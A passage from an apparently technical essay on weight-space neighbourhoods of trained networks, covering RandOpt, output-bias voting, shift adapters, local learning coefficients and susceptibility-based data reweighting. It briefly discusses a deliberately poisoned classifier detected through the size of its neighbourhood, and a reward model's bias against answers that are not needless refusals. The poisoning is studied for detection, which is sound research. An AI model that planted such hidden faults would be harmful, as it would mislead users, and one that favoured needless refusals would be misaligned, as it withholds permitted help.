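If 30 of 1,000 noisy copies beat the original by five points or more, the density at a margin of five points is 0.03. Density rose with model size at every margin tested. At a margin of zero, the share of 500 copies that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

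The zero-margin figures are weaker evidence than the increase at larger margins. Even if noise made no real difference, a copy would match or beat the original about half the time through luck in the scoring. The zero-margin rise from 0% to 64% could therefore mean mainly that noise stops doing harm as models grow, which is what Chen and colleagues found.

The other measure, spectral discordance, asks whether the same copies do well on every task. Gan and Isola scored 500 copies on seven tasks covering mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and converted each score into a percentile rank among the copies. With M tasks and a correlation C_jk between the ranks on tasks j and k, the discordance is

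D = 1 − (1/(M(M − 1))) · Σ C_jk, summed over all j ≠ k

D is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task, and 1 if their ranks on different tasks are unrelated on average. It can exceed 1 if copies that rank well on one task tend to rank badly on others, but its maximum with seven tasks is 7/6. D rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola infer that the improved copies are specialists and that larger models have a greater variety of them nearby.

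Luck would raise D just as specialisation would. If all the copies were equally good, their ranks would be random, the correlations would be near zero and D would be near 1. The copies in this experiment sampled their tokens at random, so even copies with identical weights would have received different scores. In a small model, damaging noise tends to lower all of a copy's scores together, which makes the correlations positive and D low. D could therefore rise with size only because larger models suffer less damage. Scoring the same copies on a second set of questions would help separate the two explanations, because real specialists would keep their ranks.

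Gan and Isola's experiment with a much smaller network is less open to this objection, because it shows the differences directly. They trained a network to predict the next value of a curve, then used 1,000 copies with noise added to their weights to continue a straight line. Without pretraining, small changes to the weights had almost no effect on the predictions. After training on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, the copies continued the line in many different ways, and a few came close to the right one. After training on lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect, and noise could not improve it. Variety in the training data seems to make the neighbours behave differently.

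Gan and Isola propose thinking of pretrained weights as "specifying a distribution over models". This also treats a trained model as a region, but an unusual one that is interesting because the models in it differ.

### Sample, select and vote

To exploit these neighbours, Gan and Isola devised a method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 noisy copies of the model, each with a sigma of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
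2. Score every copy on 200 training questions from the task.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. For each test question, let those 50 copies answer, and return the most common answer.

RandOpt never calculates how a change in a weight affects the loss, and the copies can all run at the same time. It raised Llama-3.1-8B from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown and Qwen2.5-3B from 79.8% to 87.1% on GSM8K. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, raised Qwen2.5-3B to 83.2% with the same amount of computation. The comparison favours RandOpt, because it uses 50 answers to each test question and GRPO uses one.

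RandOpt worked only on models already fairly capable. On Countdown, it failed to improve an early GPT-2 model, helped Qwen2.5-0.5B a little, and produced large gains only from about 1.5 billion weights up. When it started from untrained weights, performance stayed near zero at every size.

Some of the improvement on GSM8K came from putting answers in the right format. GSM8K prompts include an instruction to put the final answer after a particular marker, and a strict checker rejects a correct number in the wrong place. Gan and Isola broke down the results for Qwen2.5-3B, where RandOpt reached 86.7% under strict checking. RandOpt fixed the format on 19.0% of the questions, where the original model had already found the right number, and fixed a wrong number on another 12.3%. About three-fifths of the newly accepted answers were therefore corrections of format. A randomly changed copy that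 does better on GSM8K may mostly be better at following this one instruction.

Voting matters a great deal, since the single best copy did substantially worse than the vote. But one weight vector can still capture most of the gain. When Gan and Isola fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-1.5B on answers from the 50 selected copies, its GSM8K score rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the vote. That vector came from further training, however, and was not one of the random neighbours.

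The paper's code reused the same random numbers for weight matrices of the same shape, according to a later correction. With fully independent noise, a smaller run on Countdown gave 55.6% instead of 54.0%, so the mistake probably made little difference.

### How luck affects the best of many

Choosing the highest score among thousands of copies exaggerates how good the winner is. Take 1,000 models that each answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run, and score them on 200 questions. Assume that their errors are independent. The standard deviation of a score is

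√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The largest of 1,000 draws from a Gaussian lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 11 points too high. The winner appears to have an accuracy of 71%, although it is no better than the model in last place. The top 50 together average about 67%.

Real noisy copies agree on most questions, so the effect is smaller. Suppose all 1,000 models give the same answers to 160 of the questions and differ only on the other 40, where each is right 60% of the time, independently of the rest. The standard deviation drops to about 1.5 points and the winner's advantage to about 5.

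A held-out test, which scores the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it, removes this bias. In the example, the winner's expected score on the new questions is 60%. The original model has to answer them too, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Gan and Isola selected copies on training questions and reported accuracy on separate test questions, so selection luck did not inflate their final results. But a high score on the selection questions is not evidence that a particular copy is a specialist.

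Held-out tests also don't show where an improvement came from, because voting can help even when no voter is better than the rest. If 51 models each choose the right one of two answers 60% of the time, again with independent errors, the majority is right about 93% of the time. When there are many possible answers, as in Countdown, wrong votes tend to be spread across different answers, so the right one can win with well under half the votes. RandOpt could therefore produce a large test-set gain even if no single copy in the neighbourhood is much better than the original.

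### The same gains from frozen weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They first repeated the original experiments with Gan and Isola's code on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a chat model, and got broadly similar gains. They then added noise to only one layer, which still gave much of the improvement on Countdown. Adding noise to any one component of the first layer recovered at least 85% of the improvement.

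Finally they left every weight as it was. For each member of the ensemble, they drew one random number per token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's output score. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, member i uses

pᵢ(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(σεᵢᵥ)

and picks the most probable token. For example, a member whose random numbers lower the score of one token by 0.3 and raise that of another by 0.3 will reverse a choice between probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but not one between 0.9 and 0.1. Each member keeps the same random numbers at every step and for every question. This is why selection is still possible, since a preference that helps on the training questions may help on the test questions as well. In ordinary sampling the random numbers are new every time, and there is nothing lasting to select.

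The table compares the unchanged OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with several ways of combining 50 members, with results in per cent. The two columns on the right use selection from 1,000 candidates, or 2,000 for weight noise on Countdown.

| Task | Unchanged model | Average of selected weights | Vote over ordinary samples | Vote with weight noise | Vote with output biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 68.4 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
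| GSM8K | 87.5 | 87.6 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 62.0 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 81.3 |
| OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) | 38.0 | 36.5 | 49.8 | 46.2 | 52.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 66.1 | 74.4 | 76.4 | 73.2 |
| ROCStories (putting sentences in order) | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 31.9 | 36.3 | 39.4 | 42.7 |

On MATH-500, output biases raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for weight noise. Weight noise reached 80.7% with 5,000 candidates, so the gap depends partly on the number of candidates. In the fairest comparison, which gave both methods 5,000 candidates and used Gan and Isola's own prompts and scoring, Dufour and colleagues found no statistically clear difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Of the other six, output biases were clearly better in three and clearly worse in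 three.

Ordinary voting, with no selection and no change to the model, accounts for most of the gain on several tasks. Selection matters more when the model is weak. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached at most 34.3% with ordinary voting, compared with 37.4% with weight noise and selection.

The chemistry results give an example of a false specialist. The USPTO task is to pick one of ten reaction classes, and always picking the most common class scores 31.9%. In the comparison with 5,000 candidates, both methods scored exactly 31.9% on every Qwen model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B that was a rise from 6.3%, probably because selection found members that kept giving the same answer rather than members that knew more chemistry.

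### Are the selected copies really better?

In Dufour and colleagues' experiment, averaging the weights of the selected copies produced a model that scored within two points of the unchanged model on six of the seven tasks. On USPTO, the seventh, it scored 31.9%, exactly as much as always naming the most common class. If the selected copies owed their success to a common improvement, the average should have preserved it. Averaging 50 independent noise vectors makes the noise in each weight about seven times smaller, so an average of unselected copies would be nearly the same as the original model, but averaging would not shrink a change that the selected copies share.

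They also compared the directions of the selected perturbations and found no sign of clustering. This is weaker evidence than the failure of averaging, because the test could hardly have detected clustering. If two noise vectors each lean two standard deviations towards the same helpful direction in a space of seven billion dimensions, the cosine between them is only about four divided by seven billion.

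On Countdown, the best single randomly changed copy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct beat the original by 11 points on the questions used to select it, but by 2.4 points on held-out questions. In a comparison on 200 held-out questions, pairs of selected copies averaged 69.7%, random copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%. There was no accuracy barrier on the straight line between two selected copies or between two random ones. These copies therefore lie in a common region, but the selected ones barely differed from the random ones.

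A short calculation links the two kinds of noise. For a small perturbation, the output scores change by approximately σJε, where the matrix J contains the rate at which each score responds to each weight. Dufour and colleagues measured how often this formula predicts the new top token when weight noise changes the top token. At a sigma of 0.001 it was right 89.7% of the time, which suggests that noise at this level mostly changes the top token when the leading scores are already close. Its accuracy fell to 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. In Chen and colleagues' tests of a different model, the programming score collapsed over the same range, so the basin's edge may lie roughly where the approximation stops being accurate.

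The dispute is partly about what counts as a change to the weights. Some networks have a bias for each output, an extra weight that adds a constant to the score, so adding random numbers to their output scores is the same as perturbing those biases. Frozen-weight voting therefore doesn't prove that weight space lacks useful variation, but it does show that one can get most of the benefit without altering the model's internal computation. This makes a hidden population of better reasoners a less natural explanation.

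Dufour and colleagues accept that useful structure may still exist near the pretrained weights. The largest language model they tested had seven billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola measured the highest densities at 32 billion.

### Constant shifts that draw out abilities

If small, crude changes can make a model better at a task, the model may already have had the ability. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested this idea in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, using deliberate changes instead of random ones. They fine-tuned 18 language models from seven families with ordinary adapters, then split each adapter's effect on the model's internal activity into the average change, which is the same for every input, and the remainder, which varies from input to input.

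Across 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the constant part alone preserved 85% of the improvement, and removing it left 61%. Either part can therefore produce most of the improvement without the other.

They next trained the constant directly, using a "shift adapter" that adds one vector after each layer, the same for every token of every input. Its average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for an ordinary adapter and 62.0% for the unchanged models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 40,000 trainable numbers, while the ordinary adapter has 9.2 million. Because the shift never varies, any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen model's computation.

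A constant shift cannot add an ability the model lacks. Gröger and colleagues tested this with a task that required counting the vowels in a list of invented words and giving the remainder after division by three. They could not recover this remainder from the unchanged model's internal activity with a simple linear method. On two models, the shift adapter scored 36% and 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, while a large ordinary adapter scored 52% and 55%. The ability to respond to a constant shift also develops during pretraining. After nine billion tokens, a shift could make OLMo-2-7B write in only seven or eight of 42 non-Latin scripts, while an ordinary adapter worked for at least 40. After 105 billion tokens, the shift worked for 38 to 41.

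Gröger and colleagues use this to explain Gan and Isola's specialists. For a given task, many different shifts may work, and random noise sometimes has an effect similar to one of them. To test this explanation, they repeated the random search with a stricter check. They made 300 noisy copies at each noise level, kept the 20 that scored best on 32 questions, and tested those on 64 new ones. A copy counted as a specialist if it still wrote fluently and beat the original model by at least ten points on the new questions.

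On GSM8K they found experts in 12 of the 18 models. On average 20% of the rescored copies qualified, but 87% did for Qwen2.5-3B and at most 3% did for ten of the models. Lucky selection cannot explain these results, because the copies were rescored on new questions. However, all 20 copies of a model are compared with the same score from the original, so if the original scored low by chance, all of them would look better than they are. Answer format may also play a part, since Gan and Isola traced so many of Qwen2.5-3B's corrections to it.

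Experts were much rarer outside GSM8K. The same search on nine other behaviours, such as answering in French, talking like a pirate or repeating the input, found experts in 12 of 162 combinations of model and behaviour. They occurred mostly where Gröger and colleagues had found that a trained shift could vary widely in size and direction and still work. Among the quarter of combinations with the least room for variation, none had an expert, compared with 17% of the quarter with the most.

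In these results, some models have neighbours that are better at a particular task and stay better on new questions. But such neighbours are common only for some tasks, and their improvement can come simply from a constant shift towards something the model could already do.

### The same score with different answers

The flat region and the varied neighbours are compatible. Gan and Isola measured density with a sigma of 0.001, which is inside the range where Chen and colleagues found steady MMLU and GSM8K scores for Qwen2.5-7B. A total score depends only on how many answers are correct, so it can stay the same while many individual answers change. If a model solves 840 of 1,000 problems, a noisy copy that fails on 40 of those and solves 40 others also scores 84%, though its results differ on 8% of the problems.

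The success of voting is direct evidence for such changes, because a vote among fifty copies that gave identical answers would score no better than a single copy. On Countdown, random copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct each scored within two points of the original on held-out questions. Selected copies were individually barely better than random ones, yet a vote among them scored about 24 points above the original, so they must have been failing on different puzzles.

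This kind of exchange can't happen when the starting score is perfect and stays the same. Qwen2.5-7B starts with a safety score of 100% on AdvBench, so if its score stays at 100%, it still refuses every request it refused before. The wording of the refusals can still change, as it did for the request about the government database.

A model therefore has several regions, one inside another. The smallest contains the altered copies that produce exactly the same text as the original. A larger one contains the copies that get the same questions right, and a still larger one contains those that get the same total score. The specialists that Gan and Isola describe would fall outside the second region, but many could still be inside the third on a broad enough benchmark.

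## What does sampling around the trained weights measure?

Random noise moves a model's weights equally far in directions that sharply raise the loss and in directions that barely change it. The weights therefore leave a low-loss region along the steepest directions long before they have moved far along the flat ones. To learn the region's shape, researchers instead sample nearby weight vectors, favoring those that fit the data well. The method comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

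### A probability distribution over nearby models

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use a distribution called the local posterior. It gives each weight vector w a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

Here w* is the trained weight vector, n is the number of training examples, L(w) is the average loss on them, and |w − w*| is the distance between w and w*. The first term makes vectors with low loss more likely, and the inverse temperature β controls the strength of this effect. With nβ = 1,000, a vector whose loss is 0.01 lower than another's is about 22,000 times as likely, if both are equally far from w*. The second term makes vectors close to w* more likely, and γ controls the strength of that effect. If β were zero, only the second term would remain, and the distribution would be a Gaussian centred on w* with standard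 deviation 1/√γ in each coordinate.

In the two-weight network, the loss (ab − 1)²/2 is zero all along the valley ab = 1. With w* = (1, 1), nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, the samples have a standard deviation of about 0.1 along the valley but only 0.02 across it.

Nobody can draw exact samples from this distribution for a large network. Lau and colleagues approximate them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. The sampler starts at w* and repeats a step with three parts, where ε is the step size:

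1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on a small batch of training examples, and move downhill by εnβ/2 times that gradient.
2. Move back towards w* by εγ/2 times the current displacement from it.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation √ε to every weight.

Suppose the sampler is at (1.1, 1) in the two-weight network and ε is 0.0001. The gradient there is (0.1, 0.11), so the first part of the update changes the weights by (−0.005, −0.0055). The second part changes them by (−0.0005, 0), bringing the sampler to (1.0945, 0.9945). The third part adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is larger than either of the other changes. This noise keeps the sampler moving; without it, the sampler would settle at the bottom of the valley. Researchers usually discard the early part of the run and treat the later weight vectors as samples. Each step takes about as much computation as a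 step of ordinary training.

### Counting the constrained directions

Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weight vectors whose loss is less than c above the loss at w*. For small c, it follows the law

V(c) ~ c^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Lau and colleagues call the exponent λ the local learning coefficient.

For a bowl with loss (a² + b²)/2, the weight vectors with loss below c form a disc of radius √(2c). Its area is 2πc, so λ = 1. In the valley ab = 1, the loss is below c when ab is within √(2c) of 1. Near (1, 1), these weight vectors form a strip whose width is proportional to √c and whose length doesn't depend on c, so λ = 1/2. Halving c halves the area of the disc but reduces the area of the strip by only 29%. Each direction in which the loss rises as a square adds 1/2 to λ, and a flat direction adds nothing. A network with d weights and no flat directions would have λ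 = d/2.

The estimator is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The estimate works because the samples spread further in flatter directions. In a direction with curvature k, the samples have variance 1/(nβk + γ), and their extra loss adds ½ · nβk/(nβk + γ) to the estimate. This is close to ½ if the direction is steep and zero if it is flat. The curvature across the valley at (1, 1) is 2, so the settings above give an estimate of 0.48, close to the true 0.5.

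Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the two-weight network therefore have the same coefficient, although the second is far sharper. λ thus avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness. The estimate of λ can still depend on the coordinates, because γ penalises ordinary distance. If γ rises to 1,000, the estimate falls to 0.33 at (1, 1) but stays at 0.495 at (10, 0.1).

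The estimated coefficient changes with settings known to influence training. Lau and colleagues trained a ResNet18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each produced a lower coefficient and better test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to about zero.

### How large is the neighbourhood?

The coefficient measures how fast a region shrinks, but not its size. A bowl a hundred times as steep also has λ = 1, but a hundredth of the area. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the size of neighbourhoods in which the average KL divergence from the trained model stays below a threshold.

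"Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random" measures the neighbourhood around the trained weights by searching along many random directions for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the threshold. The volume is proportional to the average of r^N, where N is the number of weights. Some of these neighbourhoods extend infinitely far, so the paper measures volume by the probability distribution from which the starting weights were drawn. The result is the chance that a random, untrained network would already behave like the trained one. For Pythia 31M and a threshold of 0.01 nats, the paper estimates this chance at about one in 10^360,000,000.

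Numbers like this are hard to interpret because even a region that covered a tenth of the starting range in each of 31 million directions would have a probability of one in 10^31,000,000. The estimate for Pythia is about 12 decimal digits per weight. Some of that may reflect the region's distance from the starting point instead of its narrowness, because weights that have grown a lot in training have little probability under the starting distribution. The method also underestimates volume, because the average of r^N depends on rare directions in which the neighbourhood extends very far, and random sampling nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring directions that appear flat from the optimiser's records, but they don't know how much error remains.

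Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" version whose training also rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned one generalised worse and ended in a smaller neighbourhood. This difference in size appeared even on training images where the two networks' behaviour was indistinguishable, so measuring the neighbourhood can detect a fault that the network's outputs on those images don't show. The poisoned network's neighbourhood was the larger of the two for much of training, and became the smaller only after about 30,000 steps.

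Fan and colleagues found instead that the networks that generalised best were in the smallest regions, but they measured loss and varied the amount of training data. A small region can therefore mean that a network has learned more from its data or that it has learned something spurious.

The volume of Pythia's neighbourhood grew roughly as the threshold to the power N/2, as if every direction were constrained. Estimates of λ for neural networks are lower than N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their use of KL divergence or of the starting distribution explains the gap, but sampling in random directions may also contribute. In the valley ab = 1, almost every straight line from (1, 1) leaves the low-loss strip at a distance proportional to √c. A few random lines would therefore suggest an exponent of 1 instead of the true 1/2, because they would probably miss the rare lines that run nearly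 along the valley and show its length.

### Does training favour larger regions?

If training were more likely to end in larger regions, their size would help explain what networks learn. Chiang and colleagues proposed this "volume hypothesis" in 2022. They drew random weights until a network fit the training data, and found that these networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks.

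The strongest form of the hypothesis is that ordinary training draws samples from a Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false, and a bowl-shaped loss in two dimensions illustrates why. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 10 in the other, and the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1 in both. After one unit of time, gradient descent shrinks the standard deviations to e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005. Their ratio is about 8,000, whereas in a posterior it would be √10, or about 3. Equal noise in every direction would eventually correct the ratio, but the noise in real training is stronger in steep directions.

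Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version more plausible, in which the chance that training ends in a region is proportional to the region's volume, regardless of how training behaves inside it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use a related result from singular learning theory. If two solutions have equal loss but their learning coefficients differ by Δλ, the one with the lower coefficient has a higher posterior probability by a factor of roughly n^Δλ, where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples and a difference of 1, that factor is about a million. They acknowledge that this preference is still a hypothesis for ordinary training.

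### Using the neighbours to read a model

Samples from the local posterior can also show how a model would respond to different training data. Suppose a fraction h of the data comes from a new source, and let ΔL(w) be the loss of weight vector w on the new source minus its loss on the original data. The change multiplies the posterior weight of each sample by exp(−nβhΔL), so samples that do badly on the new source count for less. Let φ be any quantity that one can measure on each sample. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ. Differentiating gives

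χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

so one can calculate it from samples of the original posterior, without retraining.

In the cow and camel network, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) both fit the training data perfectly, but their losses on a photograph of a cow on sand are 0.32 and 0.72. Suppose these are the only two samples, φ is the loss on such photographs, and the new data are more photographs of cows on sand. The covariance between φ and the loss on the new data is 0.04, so the susceptibility is −0.04, and adding the photographs would lower the loss on them. If the new data were more cows on grass, both samples would have zero loss on them and the susceptibility would be zero. The susceptibility can be nonzero only because models in the same low-loss region can differ on unfamiliar inputs.

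Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied the idea to parts of a small transformer with three million weights and 16 attention heads. They let the weights of one head vary while the rest stayed fixed, and defined φ as the resulting rise in loss. They calculated the head's susceptibility to individual tokens in context. After subtracting each head's average, they read a negative value as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that the head works against that prediction.

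The largest pattern in these responses was common to all the heads. It separated the beginnings of words from their endings and explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the "induction circuit" from the rest. These heads work together to continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Earlier experiments that disabled heads one at a time had identified the same group. The separation appeared in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random seeds.

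In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M. They found 510 clusters of tokens with similar responses, such as variable names in mathematics and the commas in lists of email addresses. Half the clusters matched features found in the larger Pythia-70M with sparse autoencoders, a different tool for analysing a network's internal activity. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

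### Changing the data to change the model

Wang and Murfet run the calculation in reverse, which they call patterning. They choose a change they want in the model, solve for the reweighting of the training data that should produce it, and retrain from the start. Using the transformer that Baker and colleagues studied, Wang and Murfet reweighted the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. Removing those tokens from the loss almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving them four times their usual weight made the heads form sooner, and often produced three of them instead of the usual one or two.

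In their other experiment, they trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, but left out of the training data every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, such as "))((". A model can therefore fit the training data equally well by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. The omitted strings show which rule it learned, because only a model that checks the nesting gets them right. Across 100 models, accuracy on these strings averaged 31.0%.

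Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training examples that should raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's. They first added strings that both rules reject because of two extra closing brackets, but that are otherwise correctly nested. All 100 models trained on the new data learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.4%. Adding a second kind of string, with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, raised average accuracy to 49.7%. Only the first result came about in the predicted way. The second set of strings should have raised the counting solution's coefficient, but it lowered both coefficients, and lowered the nesting solution's more.

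In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) also tested a prediction by retraining. They trained a transformer to generate grids in which the occupied squares connect the bottom edge to the top. They predicted from susceptibilities that sparser grids would make this rule easier to learn, and models trained mostly on sparser grids did learn it faster.

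The largest application so far concerns reward models, which often prefer long or heavily formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) sampled around the trained weights of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training comparisons would affect the loss on three parts of RM-Bench, a test for reward models. In the Easy part, the better answer is longer or more formatted; in the Normal part, the styles match; and in the Hard part, the worse answer is longer or more formatted. They then solved for weights for the comparisons that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained the model.

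They also used the weights from the 9B model to train three other reward models, without any new sampling. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after reweighting, averaged over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate test.

| Base model | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 66.9 → 66.4 | 77.4 → 76.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8 → 68.1 | 41.5 → 57.6 | 64.9 → 63.8 | 71.5 → 68.3 |
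| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7 → 71.7 | 44.3 → 57.9 | 67.7 → 66.5 | 79.4 → 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 → 84.2 | 46.6 → 49.4 | 68.1 → 68.2 | 77.9 → 77.3 |

For the 9B model, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The model depends less on style, but it is no better at judging content, since its accuracy on the Normal part fell from 70.6% to 69.1%. The intervention also reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy comparisons where the model should prefer a helpful answer to a needless refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. When they reset the weights of those comparisons to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained.

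Neither benchmark is a fully independent test. One defined the target and also measured the result, and Wang and colleagues consulted the other, RewardBench 2, while choosing their settings. The theory also can't guarantee the outcome, because it assumes small changes to the training data and these were too large. About 5% of the comparisons received negative weights, which Wang and colleagues handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Still, a simpler reweighting based on length alone did far worse, so the sampling, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours, contributed something useful.

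The data weights that worked for Gemma 2 9B also worked for the 2B and 27B models. This complicates the view that a trained model is a region of nearby solutions, because the three models have different numbers of parameters and their regions therefore lie in different spaces. Wang and colleagues infer that the susceptibilities reflect something about the data, not only the model they came from.

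### Does the sampler stay in a region?

Calling the sampled weight vectors "the model" assumes that the sampler explores a definite set of similar models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give reasons to doubt this for larger networks. In Pythia-1B, standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull towards the trained weights strong enough to prevent this, the loss hardly affected the samples, which were essentially Gaussian noise. They also ran the standard sampler on individual attention heads and feed-forward layers throughout training. In 90.5% of these runs, the average loss was higher in the second half of the retained samples than in the first, so the sampler had not settled.

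Theory also gives reason for concern. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the existing proofs that such samplers work assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows. Networks with several layers can violate this assumption even when every layer is linear, because the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N. In the two-weight network, where N = 2, the gradient far from the valley grows as the cube of the distance, so one large jump can lead to a larger one and the sampler can diverge.

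Hitchcock and Hoogland replied with a benchmark that compares five samplers on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Mathematicians have recently worked out exact learning coefficients for these networks, so a sampler's estimates can be checked against them. Each sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but plain Langevin sampling often diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. RMSProp-SGLD, a version that adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by their true coefficients. It also gave more consistent estimates for the attention heads of a small language model, where nobody knows the correct values.

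The samplers can recover information about the shape of the loss, though no theory yet explains why. But the benchmark covers only linear networks, and the samplers' errors depended on how many flat directions surrounded the trained weights. Matching one known exponent also doesn't show that the sampled models behave like the original.

The estimates also depend on the settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates of one trained model's coefficient changed steadily with the logarithm of γ, and concludes that estimates are comparable only at fixed settings. Researchers also choose very different values of β. Lau and colleagues set it to 1/log n, which for 74,508 examples would make nβ about 6,600, but Wang and colleagues used an nβ of 300 for their reward model.

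Better tuning might not reveal a natural size for the region. Ji and colleagues calculated how many directions would count as constrained in Pythia-1B at different ratios of nβ to γ. As the ratio rose from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the count grew about sixteenfold, roughly as the ratio to the power 0.6, with no sign of levelling off. There is no sharp division between constrained and unconstrained directions, so the region's boundary depends on the researcher's settings.

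Differences between models or between checkpoints can still be meaningful if the sampling settings are held fixed. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) compares sampled estimates of each training example's influence with the effect of removing the example and retraining. The agreement changed smoothly with β, γ and the step size, so small tuning errors need not ruin an estimate.

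The choice of data also affects what the sampler finds, because a component can be tightly constrained for one task and barely constrained for another. Ji and colleagues ranked the 144 components of the fully trained Pythia-1B once by estimated learning coefficient and once by how much disabling each component changed predictions on artificial strings of brackets. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

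Ordinary training does not draw from this posterior, but predictions based on it have often come true under ordinary training. That is the best reply to these doubts, and it is good evidence that the loss around a trained weight vector carries information about how the model would change with different data. It is weaker evidence that the model is the region, because a property of a single point can depend on its surroundings, as the slope of a hill at one spot depends on the height of the ground nearby. Someone who identifies a model with its exact weights can therefore accept all these measurements as facts about w* and the data.

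### Do the sampled models behave alike?

Ji and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They changed one component of Pythia-1B at a time with Gaussian noise and accepted a changed model only if its predictions on the bracket task stayed close to the original's. For instance, the average KL divergence could be at most 0.02 nats, and accuracy could change by at most two percentage points. They then weighted the accepted models by their loss to get samples from a version of the local posterior with an explicit boundary.

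The test covered 33 components at 154 checkpoints, with 256 changed models each time. All 256 passed in 99.96% of cases when the noise was 2.5% of the weights' typical size, in 88.5% at 10% noise, and in 52% at 20%. So for a single component and a single task, there is a region of models that behave alike, and these results show roughly how far it extends.

Sampling inside that region revealed little beyond what the trained weight vector already determines. At the smallest of these noise levels, the average KL divergence matched a prediction from the curvature at w* to within 0.04%. The standard sampler, which left the region, gave estimates that rose as the model learned to track how far back the last unclosed bracket was, while none of the measurements inside the region did. But those estimates averaged over models whose predictions had changed, so they describe the wider surroundings of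 w* rather than a set of models equivalent to it.

Wang and colleagues also measured behaviour across samples by calculating each sampled reward model's loss on RM-Bench. However, they used these losses to compute covariances and did not test whether the samples shared the original model's biases. None of these studies sampled around a chatbot's weights and checked how often the resulting models refuse harmful requests or deceive their users.

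## How far can fine-tuning move a model before its behaviour changes?

A model's weights usually change because somebody fine-tunes it. Developers adapt a released chatbot to new tasks, and their customers often adapt it again. If we treat a model as a region of nearby solutions, we can't tell whether the weights are still inside it just by measuring how far each round of fine-tuning has moved them. The region extends much further in some directions than in others, and the direction of fine-tuning depends on the data.

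### Three kinds of direction

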